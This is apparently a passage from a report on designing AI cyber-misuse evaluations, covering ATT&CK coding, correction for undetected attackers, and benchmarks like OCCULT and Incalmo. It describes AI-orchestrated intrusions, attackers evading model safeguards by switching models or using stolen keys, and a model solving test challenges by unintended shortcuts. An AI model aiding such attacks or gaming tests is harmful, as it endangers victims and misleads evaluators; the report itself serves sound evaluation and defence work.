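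All 13,873 observations matched an ATT&CK entry, which might suggest that the catalogue covered everything the attackers did. But coders who extract techniques in order to match them to ATT&CK will tend to find things that ATT&CK contains. In version 18 they had nowhere to record how GTG-1002 linked the stages of its attacks. Even with MITRE's newer AI-focused techniques, an evaluator should record some facts separately for each case:

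- whether a person or the model chose the next step
- how many stages ran without a person's approval
- how many targets the attacker pursued at once
- what tools the attacker had connected to the model.

Without these details, nobody can reconstruct the attacker's scaffolding for a test.

### How unusual the techniques were

Verizon wanted to know whether attackers were using AI for familiar techniques or rare ones. MITRE publishes a list of known malware and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon's analysts counted the programs on this list that use it. They considered techniques used by fewer programs to be rarer.

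The median observation, out of 9,897, involved a technique with 55 known programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations, or about 250, involved a technique with one known program or none. One of these rare techniques hides malicious code in the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. The common techniques that attackers asked for help with included disguising files and deleting traces of an intrusion.

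The median of 55 is taken over observations, so a popular technique counts every time it was observed. If Verizon had counted each technique once, the median would probably have been lower. Guru and colleagues report 39 more accounts than Verizon but almost 4,000 more observations. That is over 100 for each extra account, far more than even the busiest users had, so Verizon must have filtered or counted the observations differently. The share of rare techniques could depend on what it left out.

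For a misuse evaluation, the finding matters mainly for the baseline. If dozens of programs already perform a technique, many criminals could have bought, copied or adapted one without AI, so a test that gives its control group no tools would exaggerate the uplift. Still, a well-known technique can be beyond a beginner's ability, and Verizon concludes that AI is making such techniques available to less sophisticated attackers. The rarity measure doesn't show whether AI saved an expert an hour or enabled a novice to do something for the first time.

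The measure also cannot detect new methods, because every technique in the data already has an ATT&CK entry. Even a new exploit usually fits an old category. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* codes GTG-1002's custom-built exploit as "Exploit Public-Facing Application", the same entry a coder would use for an attack on a flaw that has been public for years. So a criminal who used AI to find an unknown flaw could look conventional in Verizon's figures.

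Verizon's data stop in February 2026, and the company warned that its conclusion might be out of date by publication in May.

### Coding errors

MITRE and Anthropic have both coded GTG-1002, so their results are a rare check on how far two coders agree. Anthropic counted 30 techniques, whereas MITRE lists 26 entries. Three techniques Anthropic names are missing from MITRE's list: logging in to other machines over SSH (a standard tool for remote access), exploiting remote services, and compressing stolen data before removing it. The first two are forms of lateral movement, which MITRE mentions in its summary of the campaign but doesn't include in its list of techniques.

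An evaluator who relied on MITRE's list might design a test based on GTG-1002 that left out lateral movement, which Guru and colleagues found was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole dataset.

Some of the disagreement can be explained without assuming that either organisation made a mistake. MITRE's entries cite Anthropic's published report, while Anthropic had the account data. The two organisations also used different versions of the catalogue. MITRE's list includes a technique for generating content, which MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) dates to 25 March 2026, too late for version 18. The totals also depend on the counting rule, since MITRE's 26 entries fall to 22 if sub-techniques of the same technique count only once.

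Guru and colleagues give no error rate for their coding. Errors would distort the figures for rare techniques most. Suppose that 54 of 832 accounts really used AI for lateral movement, and that a coder misses 10% of them and wrongly adds 3% of the other 778. The coder would record about 49 correct cases and 23 false ones, and the total of 72 would be a third too high. If 560 accounts really used AI to write malware, the same error rates would give a count of about 512, which is only 9% too low.

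Evaluators can estimate such errors by having two people code a sample of cases independently. Simple agreement is a misleading measure for rare techniques, because two coders who never recorded lateral movement would agree every time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each record lateral movement in 6.5% of accounts and agree on 94% of all accounts. They would agree on about 88% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.5. The sample should include the original account logs, because two coders working from the same summary will both miss whatever its writer left out.

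Changes to the catalogue can make old counts hard to compare with new ones. In April 2026, MITRE split Defense Evasion, the largest category in Anthropic's data, into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. The figure of 84.4% of accounts in the old category is therefore not directly comparable with a later figure for either new tactic. Evaluators should record which version they used and keep the case summaries so that they can recode the cases.

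### Requests and successes

An entry in this dataset means that a user sought or obtained AI help with a technique. Verizon explains that the data include users who had Claude write code for a technique and users who had Claude carry it out as an agent. A user who got a password-stealing script and never ran it could therefore have the same entry as one who stole a company's passwords.

Phishing shows how far attackers' requests to AI can differ from their results. It made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, ahead of exploiting software flaws at 32%. But in the breaches Verizon studied, attackers got in by phishing only 16% of the time, the same as the year before, while exploiting flaws reached 31% and became the most common way in. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful, even if it improves attackers' English.

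That reading is plausible, but phishing's share of breaches would also stay steady if phishing and other attacks all became more successful together. The periods also overlap only partly, since the breach data run from October 2024 to November 2025 and the Anthropic data begin in March 2025. Verizon studies breaches of organisations, so its figures would not show any improvement in scams against individuals.

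GTG-1002 shows the same gap within one case. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with some. The group's list of 30 techniques would be the same whether it had breached one target or all of them. To estimate success rates, an evaluator has to code each target and its outcome separately, and mark outcomes that nobody could establish as unknown, because someone might later count a blank as a failure.

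## Correcting for misuse that nobody sees

The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues coded belonged to people who used Claude, got caught, and left enough detail for a coder to work with. Attackers who did not meet all three conditions are missing from the figures, and they may be quite different from those who did. Before choosing which attackers to test for, an evaluator has to work out who is missing and roughly how many.

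### How cases drop out of the record

Six filters can keep real misuse out of the published record. One involves open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machines because the developers release the weights.

| Filter | What the record loses | How attackers look as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of another company's model or a self-hosted one | Attackers who never touch the developer's service | Weaker, if skilled attackers are likeliest to leave |
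| Evasion of detection | Careful attackers | Weaker |
| Too little detail to code | Brief, clumsy attempts, but also skilled work split between services | Usually stronger |
| Publication of notable cases only | Ordinary misuse | Stronger |
| Bans | Whatever the operation would have done next | Weaker |
| Delay | Recent misuse, especially of new models | Weaker |

The malware VoidLink shows how easily a skilled attacker's use of AI can escape notice. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), analysts at the security company first took VoidLink for the work of a coordinated team over several months. Then the developer accidentally exposed planning documents, which showed that one person had built a working version in about a week with a commercial AI coding tool. Nothing in the malware itself had revealed this. Check Point's *The Agentic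 Era Arrives* concludes that the use of AI by skilled attackers is "almost certainly underestimated". That inference is sensible, but an evaluator cannot work out the size of the underestimate from one lucky discovery.

Attackers can also hide by using stolen access. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to its service and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners.

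The filters that make attackers look stronger are easier to correct than the failure to detect misuse. A developer that publishes only its most striking cases could also publish a count of all the cases it found, broken down by skill and outcome, but it cannot count the cases it never found.

Bans mainly distort the record of whether misuse succeeded. Anthropic banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages and attracted little engagement. Anthropic says it acted before the network could build an audience, so the ban may partly explain the low engagement. Statisticians call such a case censored because observation stopped before the outcome was known.

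Suppose a developer finds ten operations, bans four in their first week, and watches the other six run for three months, during which three succeed. Counting the four early bans as failures gives a success rate of 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%. The 50% figure is fairer if the developer caught those four by luck, but too high if it caught them because they were clumsy.

Two delays affect a model's misuse record. After a model's release, attackers need time to get access and build tools around it, so the record is empty at first, even if the model could be very useful to them. Investigators then need time to find and write up each case, so the latest quarter nearly always appears to have less misuse than it did. An evaluator can correct for this second delay if earlier cases show how long publication usually takes. For example, if a developer has published 20 cases from the latest quarter,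 and in the past only 40% of a quarter's cases had been published by this point, the eventual total will probably be about 50.

### Where blocked attackers go

A refusal or a ban may move an attack elsewhere rather than stop it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave scientists in unsupported regions covert access to its models. The operator was back within days. The platform also sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

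The same report describes how the Chinese AI company Zhipu harvested answers from American models to train its own. Zhipu wanted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up on Fable when its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. A record of misuse on Fable alone would suggest that the problem had gone away.

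Other attackers use several models from the start. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to play the fake partners, a second company's model to suggest replies for its paid human workers, and a third model to make the pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a Russian influence operation, which OpenAI had already disrupted in 2024, used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In both cases, each developer saw only one stage of the work and could have mistaken it for a small or unambitious project.

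Some organisations run models on their own machines. According to OpenAI, the Chinese law enforcement user it banned had ChatGPT edit reports that mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform runs on a local model, so the ban did not affect it.

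Security companies disagree about how many criminals have done the same. Check Point Research studied criminal forums in January and February 2026 and found growing interest in self-hosted models but limited practical use. One established seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Flashpoint (2026), which sells threat intelligence, says that attackers gained the skill to run customised models privately in the first half of 2026, and that most malicious generation now happens where defenders cannot see it.

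Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since open-weight models improved during those months. Check Point Research's account is easier to trust for ordinary criminals because it rests on what they told each other. But the company points out that those who discuss their methods on forums are mostly the less capable ones, so its findings provide little evidence about states or skilled groups. Flashpoint's claim that activity has moved out of sight is hard to check.

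For each case in the record, evaluators should therefore note whether the attacker had another model available. They should not count a refusal as a prevented attack unless they know what the attacker did next.

### Dividing by the detection probability

The detection probability is the chance that a case of misuse is noticed and recorded. When it differs between groups of attackers, the record over-represents the groups that are more likely to be detected.

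Suppose 900 low-skill attackers and 100 skilled ones misuse AI in a year. If investigators detect half of the low-skill attackers and 5% of the skilled ones, they see 450 low-skill attackers and 5 skilled ones. Skilled attackers then make up 1.1% of the attackers detected, although they are 10% of all attackers.

To reverse the calculation, divide the number seen in each group by that group's detection probability:

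estimated number = number seen / detection probability

Dividing by the right probabilities gives 450 / 0.5 = 900 and 5 / 0.05 = 100. But a real evaluator would not know that the second probability was 5%. If they assumed 2%, the same five cases would imply 250 skilled attackers.

| | Low-skill attackers | Skilled attackers | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Corrected, assuming 5% detection of the skilled | 900 | 100 | 10% |
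| Corrected, assuming 2% detection of the skilled | 900 | 250 | 21.7% |

A difference of three percentage points in an assumption more than doubles the estimate. Chance also affects the estimate when the count is so small. With 100 skilled attackers and a true detection probability of 5%, investigators could easily have caught three or eight instead of five, which would have given an estimate of 60 or 160.

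The probability of detecting an attacker can be as low as 5% even when investigators are competent, because the probabilities of passing each filter multiply. Suppose half of skilled attackers use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, the company notices 20% of those attackers, and half of the ones it notices leave enough detail to code. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%. If only a fifth of skilled attackers used hosted models, it would be 2%. For low-skill attackers, higher figures of 80%, 70% and 90% would give about 50%.

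The correction has to use a separate probability for each group, because the bias comes from the difference between groups. For example, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Dividing every count by 0.15 would multiply them all by 6.7 but leave skilled attackers at 1.1% of the total.

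A developer could estimate those probabilities by having its own testers imitate attackers of different skill levels and counting how many its investigators catch. The estimate would depend on how realistic the imitation was, and testers who know the company's defences might evade them too easily. Even a rough range would be useful, though, because an evaluator who believed the 1.1% figure might leave skilled attackers out of the tests, whereas anything between 10% and 22% would justify including them.

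### Estimating hidden attackers from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same arithmetic can estimate the total number of attackers from the overlap between two lists of them.

Suppose one company has identified 60 attackers and another has identified 40, and 12 names appear on both lists. The first company has found 12 of the second company's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of attackers in general, its 60 names are 30% of a total of 200. In symbols, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of names in common:

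N = n₁n₂ / m = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different attackers, so the estimate implies another 112 whom neither company has found. The estimate relies on only 12 matches, so chance alone gives it a 95% range of very roughly 120 to 270.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an attacker more likely to be on the other. Companies break this assumption whenever they share leads. Anthropic began investigating a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI found a pro-Russian campaign in Africa by following a lead from Meta. Such tips help security, but they make the estimate too low. If the first company told the second about 20 attackers that the second had missed, the second list would grow to 60 names and the overlap to 32. The estimate would then fall to 60 × 60 / 32, or about 113, although the number of attackers had not changed.

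The remedy is to record how each investigation began and exclude from each company's list any case that started with a tip from the other company. Published reports sometimes include this information, but too inconsistently for an outsider to do the calculation.

Missed matches instead make the estimate too high. OpenAI found that an influence operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor OpenAI had already disrupted, and it credited the detail in Anthropic's report for the connection. Companies would miss such links if they published less detail. If the two companies in the example recognised only six of their 12 shared attackers, the estimate would double to 400.

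The lists must also count attackers rather than accounts. Anthropic reports that one operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, while a single account elsewhere served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller.

Even with perfect matching, the estimate would miss many of the skilled attackers who evade every company. In the earlier hypothetical of 900 low-skill and 100 skilled attackers, suppose two companies each independently detect half of the low-skill attackers and 5% of the skilled ones. Each list would have about 455 names, with about 225 in common, and the formula would give roughly 919 attackers instead of 1,000. Nearly all of the missing 81 would be skilled. Estimating the skilled group separately would avoid this bias in principle, but with only five skilled attackers on each list, there would usually be no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero.

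An overlap estimate also covers only people who had some chance of appearing on both lists, so the 200 do not include attackers who run a model at home.

### What zero cases can rule out

Sometimes the record contains no cases of a particular kind of misuse. An evaluator can still put an upper limit on how common it is. If a share p of attackers do something, the chance that none of n randomly chosen attackers does it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

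p = 3 / n

If none of n attackers used a technique, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate of use is no higher than about 3/n. If none of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' data had used a certain technique, the limit would be 3/832, or 0.36%.

That limit would apply only to accounts that passed through the same filters as those 832, and it would not cover models released after the data ended. Even a limit of 0.36% would allow 36 cases among 10,000 similar accounts, which would be far too many if the misuse were work on a biological weapon.

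With few cases, the limit is so high that it is almost useless. In its 2025 report, OpenAI presented three case studies of cyber operations and found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, but the exact formula gives a limit of 63%. Even if the three had been a random sample, more than half of all such operations could have gained new capabilities without any of them appearing in the sample.

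An empty record is even weaker evidence when detection is unlikely. If investigators detect 5% of skilled attackers and have seen none, there could easily be about 60 of them, since 3 / 0.05 = 60. At 2%, there could be 150. An evaluator should therefore ask how likely investigators were to notice a case before treating its absence as evidence. Finding no cases would be good evidence against a noisy, common fraud but very weak evidence against quiet preparation by a state laboratory.

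### How long developers' visibility will last

Developers' logs are the clearest evidence of how attackers use AI, but they are useful only while attackers keep using hosted models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three conditions, any one of which would probably be enough to make attackers leave: open-weight models become about as cost-effective as hosted ones, safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

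The first condition is closer to being met. AISI tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives AISI's overall estimate of the gap as four to seven months.

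The gap between open-weight and closed models does not shrink steadily, though. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains AISI had recorded. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) noted that open-weight models might not match them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the newest closed models in a joint British and American government evaluation, according to Aspen Digital.

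A gap of four to seven months can be shorter than the delay in publishing a case. The oldest activity in Anthropic's September 2026 report was nine months old. By the time such a case is public, an open-weight model may already be able to do similar work, and the next attacker to try it may not appear in any developer's logs. But AISI's narrow tasks are easier than complete attacks, so the gap could be wider for a long autonomous intrusion.

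Attackers also have reasons to stay with hosted models. Coding agents are convenient, and 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude Code. Check Point Research cites tests by the makers of RAPTOR, an open-source security tool. In those tests, leading commercial models reliably wrote exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per vulnerability, while code from locally run models was "often broken". The tests predate GLM-5.2, so the difference has probably narrowed. Stolen keys make hosted models cheaper still, because the victim pays the bill.

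Developers will probably lose sight of states and well-funded groups first. These have the hardware to run their own models and the strongest reasons for secrecy, and some already run their own models. Low-skill criminals are likely to keep using hosted models for as long as those are easier to use. Attackers who need the best models will also have to use hosted ones, at least until open-weight models catch up, so developers should still see some of the most demanding attempts for several months after each major release.

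The other sources also have weaknesses. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* expects criminals to move from open forums to private channels, and AI agents to get better at hiding traces of their activity on the machines they attack. It suggests building more honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypots and evidence from breaches can both reveal what an AI agent does whichever model it runs on, although careful attackers may recognise a honeypot. Google already draws on both Gemini activity and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business, so it may still see an attacker who has stopped using Gemini.

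Evaluators will need to revise their detection probabilities whenever open-weight models improve substantially. In the hypothetical above, if the detection probability fell from 5% to 2%, the number of skilled attackers detected in a year would fall from five to two, even though all 100 were still active. A developer reading its own logs could easily credit the drop to better safeguards.

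## Building tests from observed attack chains

After counting what attackers use AI for, and allowing for those who escape notice, an evaluator has to turn the results into tests. In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a detailed published example, Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods that people buy, and an evaluator can track the cost of a basket of attacks that people attempt. A model that makes those attacks much cheaper is a cause for concern.

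The method has four stages: choose the basket of attack chains, find the bottlenecks in each chain, test the model on those bottlenecks, and combine the results into a score for how much the model cuts attackers' costs.

### Choosing the basket

The records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI came from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and covered over 20 countries. One of the main sources was a study of how known, organised and persistent hacking groups, of the kind governments often sponsor, had used Gemini. Most of the examples Rodriguez and colleagues list are small requests, such as adding encryption to existing malware, making a fraudulent business email more persuasive or finding sensitive documents in a large dataset. They combined these records with breach investigations by Mandiant and a public list of major incidents.

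They then chose attack types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The basket has seven:

- phishing
- malware
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks.

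Expert judgement already matters here, because experts deciding which attacks are likely to benefit from AI have to guess at what the tests are supposed to find out. An attack that they wrongly dismiss will never be tested. The seven types are also so broad that a security textbook might list much the same ones. The records are more useful within each chain, where Rodriguez and colleagues weight individual techniques by how often attackers use them.

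The basket's only techniques for the final stage of the chain, acting on the objective, are ways of getting stolen data out of a network. It has no technique corresponding to GTG-2002's use of Claude to read victims' accounts and set ransom demands.

### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list of bottlenecks from Mandiant's case files, then checked it with a survey. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated, for two of the attacks, how many working days and how much money each stage would take a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

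| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a weapon | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Acting on the objective | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivering the weapon | 4 | 8.3% |
| Remote control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installing software | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares limit how much a model can save an attacker at each stage. If AI made exploitation free, the average attack would cost only about 10% less. Halving the cost of preparing the weapon would save 18%. A test set of exploitation puzzles would therefore leave out the stages that account for most of an attack's cost.

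The estimates are rough, though. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of acting on the objective falls from $525,000 to $16,500. For six of the 13 attacks, one expert made the estimate and a second only commented on it.

A Google expert is also a poor model for a petty criminal. An expert may quickly exploit a weakness that a beginner might never manage to exploit, however long they had. An evaluator worried about beginners would need to repeat the survey with a beginner as the reference attacker, and would probably find different bottlenecks.

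### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns at each challenge and could run one command per turn. It solved 11: both of the trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Experts had helped set these difficulty levels too.

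The paper gives success rates for four groups of skills but not the number of challenges in each. If every challenge belongs to exactly one group, there is only one way to divide the 50 challenges that matches both the rates and the total of 11 solved. The last column shows the resulting number of challenges in each group.

| Skill group | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
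| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

If that division is right, the two lowest rates each reflect only one solved challenge, and solving a second reconnaissance challenge would have doubled the reconnaissance rate to 22%.

The model often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues think it did better at operational security because those challenges need fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

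They also found that evaluations in general concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping a foothold in a network. The accounts later coded by Guru and colleagues support this, since most used AI to avoid defences. Google's own set may have had the same bias, because exploitation appears to be its largest group.

The last stage of the method remained mostly a proposal. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a colour-coded map of possible savings, but not an overall cost score. Success rates are a weak substitute for that score, because a model could fail every challenge and still save an expert half a day on each, or solve them all no faster than a person would.

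### Weighting the results

To get one number from several skill groups, an evaluator multiplies each success rate by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Each s is a success rate, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights below are hypothetical. The second row could describe criminals who mostly want help writing and hiding malware, and the third could describe an attacker whose plan depends on breaking into a well-maintained system.

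| Weighting | Operational security | Malware development | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 21.8% |
| Malware and hiding | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 28.5% |
| Exploitation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 12.5% |

The same model on the same challenges looks more than twice as capable under the second weighting as under the third. Even a plain total, such as Gemini's 11 out of 50 (22%), weights each skill by the number of challenges that happened to test it.

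Giving a large weight to a skill with few tests also makes the score sensitive to single results. Under the third weighting, solving one more exploitation challenge would raise the score from 12.5% to about 17%. Evaluators should write the most tests for the skills they plan to weight most heavily.

### Rare techniques that cause great harm

The obvious way to weight each technique is by how often attackers use AI for it. Splunk's *Autonomous Adversaries* takes a related approach. It tests how well three models from 2024 could help with ATT&CK techniques, and combines the results with five years of data on how often attackers use each one.

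How often attackers use a technique can differ from how often they ask AI for help with it. They might rarely ask because the models they have tried are bad at it. Weights based on AI misuse would then be too low for that technique just as new models were becoming good at it. Frequencies from all attacks, with or without AI, avoid this problem, but they include techniques for which attackers already have cheap tools and don't need a model.

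Weighting a test by frequency can leave out rare but important behaviour, such as lateral movement. In Anthropic's data, lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, but it was so rare that a 100-item test in the same proportions would contain at most one item on it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes a test of 100 requests for help with common ATT&CK techniques. The requests cover eight tactics, but not lateral movement.

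Weighting by harm means multiplying the number of attackers who use a technique by the harm that AI's help adds per attacker. Suppose that 600 attackers get help with phishing, which adds $1,000 of harm each, and 65 get help with lateral movement, which adds $50,000 each. Phishing counts about nine times as much as lateral movement when weighted by frequency, but lateral movement counts more than five times as much when weighted by harm ($3.25 million against $600,000).

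Nobody has good figures for the harm per attacker, and Anthropic's risk scores cannot replace them. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored only a fifth higher than average, so multiplying frequency by risk score would barely raise the technique's priority. The scores can still help an evaluator choose what to test. Guru and colleagues found that stealing passwords from an operating system, logging in to other machines remotely and planting web shells (hidden pages that give remote control of a server) were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than among all accounts. Targeted phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts, so a test of it does little to distinguish dangerous attackers from others.

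An evaluator can calculate both scores from the same test results and should publish both. The frequency-weighted score describes what a typical malicious user would gain. The harm-weighted score is more relevant to deciding whether to release a model, even though its weights are much less certain.

### From single skills to whole attacks

Any weighted average lets a high score on one skill make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable when a criminal gives AI one job and does the rest by hand, but an agent working alone has to get through every stage. If a complete attack needed one success in each of the four skill groups, and the successes were independent, Gemini 2.0 Flash's chance of completing it would be 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.1111 × 0.0625, or about one in 1,200.

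Google has since built tests of complete attacks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on the 12 hard challenges from the original 50 and on 13 new ones, which together cover all seven types of attack in the basket. Each new challenge has several stages, such as finding a way in, mapping the network and then breaking into a second system. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 old challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but completed none of the new ones. Google decided that the model had passed an early-warning threshold but remained below the level at which it would expect severe additional harm.

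Success on the old challenges did not reliably predict success on the new ones. A model with an 11 in 12 chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete 71% of attacks, or about nine out of 13. The individual stages may have been harder in the new set, or the difficulty may come from having to keep track of a long operation and recover from mistakes.

Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A criminal who failed 200 times on one company's network would probably be noticed, but could instead try once at each of 200 companies. Gemini 3 Pro also solved two of the 11 challenges by shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have solved them as intended. An evaluator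 who looked only at the final score would have missed the shortcuts.

Google's results are now a year old. By June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues thought that puzzles of this kind might be reaching the limit of what they can measure. They also thought that AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggested the same about simulated networks without defenders.

### MITRE's OCCULT

Google began with whole attacks, whereas MITRE starts from individual techniques and adds realism step by step. Its paper *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for writing such tests and three trial benchmarks. One benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about offensive methods, and DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of them correctly. In others, a model acts as an attacker in CyberLayer, a simulated network that responds to commands as a real one would.

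The multiple-choice tests are vulnerable to memorisation. According to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*, one set, which covers 44 ATT&CK techniques in 30 questions, randomises the details so that a model cannot simply repeat an answer it has seen.

The simulation can record how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. MITRE's engineers connect models to Caldera, its tool for imitating real attackers, and measure how many traces the agent leaves for defenders to find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. If two agents steal the same data but one sets off 40 alarms and the other sets off none, a capture-the-flag score would rate them equally, even though the first is much less useful to a spy.

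### Copies of real breaches

Some evaluators rebuild the network from a famous attack and have a model attack it. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, attackers entered two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found passwords stored in plain text on one of the servers and used them to take personal data from 48 databases.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) includes a copy of this network among its 40 test networks, which have 22 to 50 machines each and are based partly on reports of real attacks. When Claude Sonnet 4 typed its own commands with the help of an expert's prompt, it reached at least one valuable target in only three networks. It succeeded in 37 with a toolkit, also called Incalmo, that lets the model choose high-level steps, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and leaves the detailed commands to specialised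 programs. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

The difference between three and 37 came entirely from the scaffolding, so an evaluator who copies the victim's network accurately but gives the model worse tools than attackers have could badly misjudge the danger. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to a set of hacking tools, a setup closer to the scaffolding that produced 37 than to the one that produced three.

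The toolkit could also exaggerate what criminals would achieve on other networks. Anthropic worked on the research with Carnegie Mellon University. In describing an earlier version, it noted that the toolkit's developers had built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. Singer and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if it reached one valuable target. In the Equifax scenario, taking one database would have been enough, although the real attackers took data from 48.

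### Replaying a known group

An evaluator can copy the attacker instead of the victim. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest working out which stages of a group's known methods AI would make easier. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state-sponsored group that uses elaborate deception to get into the networks of charities, journalists and academics. A testing team could then imitate the group as it would operate with AI.

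Replays of this kind are mainly useful for checking defences. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant, aiming to find weaknesses before a real attacker did.

A single replay is weak evidence of uplift, because the group may already succeed without the model. The evaluator would have to run it twice, first with the tools the group is known to use and then with the model added, and compare the time, cost and success of the two runs. Even then, a strict replay holds the group's methods fixed, so it would miss any changes the group makes to them because of AI, which may be AI's most important effect.

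### Memorised attacks and empty networks

Famous attacks are convenient to copy because investigators have published many reports on them, but a model may have read those reports in training. When Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax copy with ordinary command-line tools, the model immediately recognised the 2017 flaw and reproduced a known exploit for it. It completed the attack in two of five trials. Without the special toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the same tests.

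Remembering a public flaw helps a model attack companies that haven't fixed it, so the Equifax result is fair evidence about old, neglected systems but poor evidence about how the model would cope with an unfamiliar flaw. To estimate how much the model relies on memory, an evaluator can build a second network with the same structure but a different flaw, new names and a new layout. If the model succeeds in 60% of trials on the Equifax copy and 35% on the second network, up to 25 percentage points may be due to familiarity, provided that the new flaw is no harder to exploit.

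Each scenario in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* is a disguised version of a real incident. Irregular extracts the decisions the attacker made and the constraints they faced, then arranges these as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It builds a new network around this tree. Some scenarios include simulated employees who may fall for a deception. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how closely a scenario follows the original incident.

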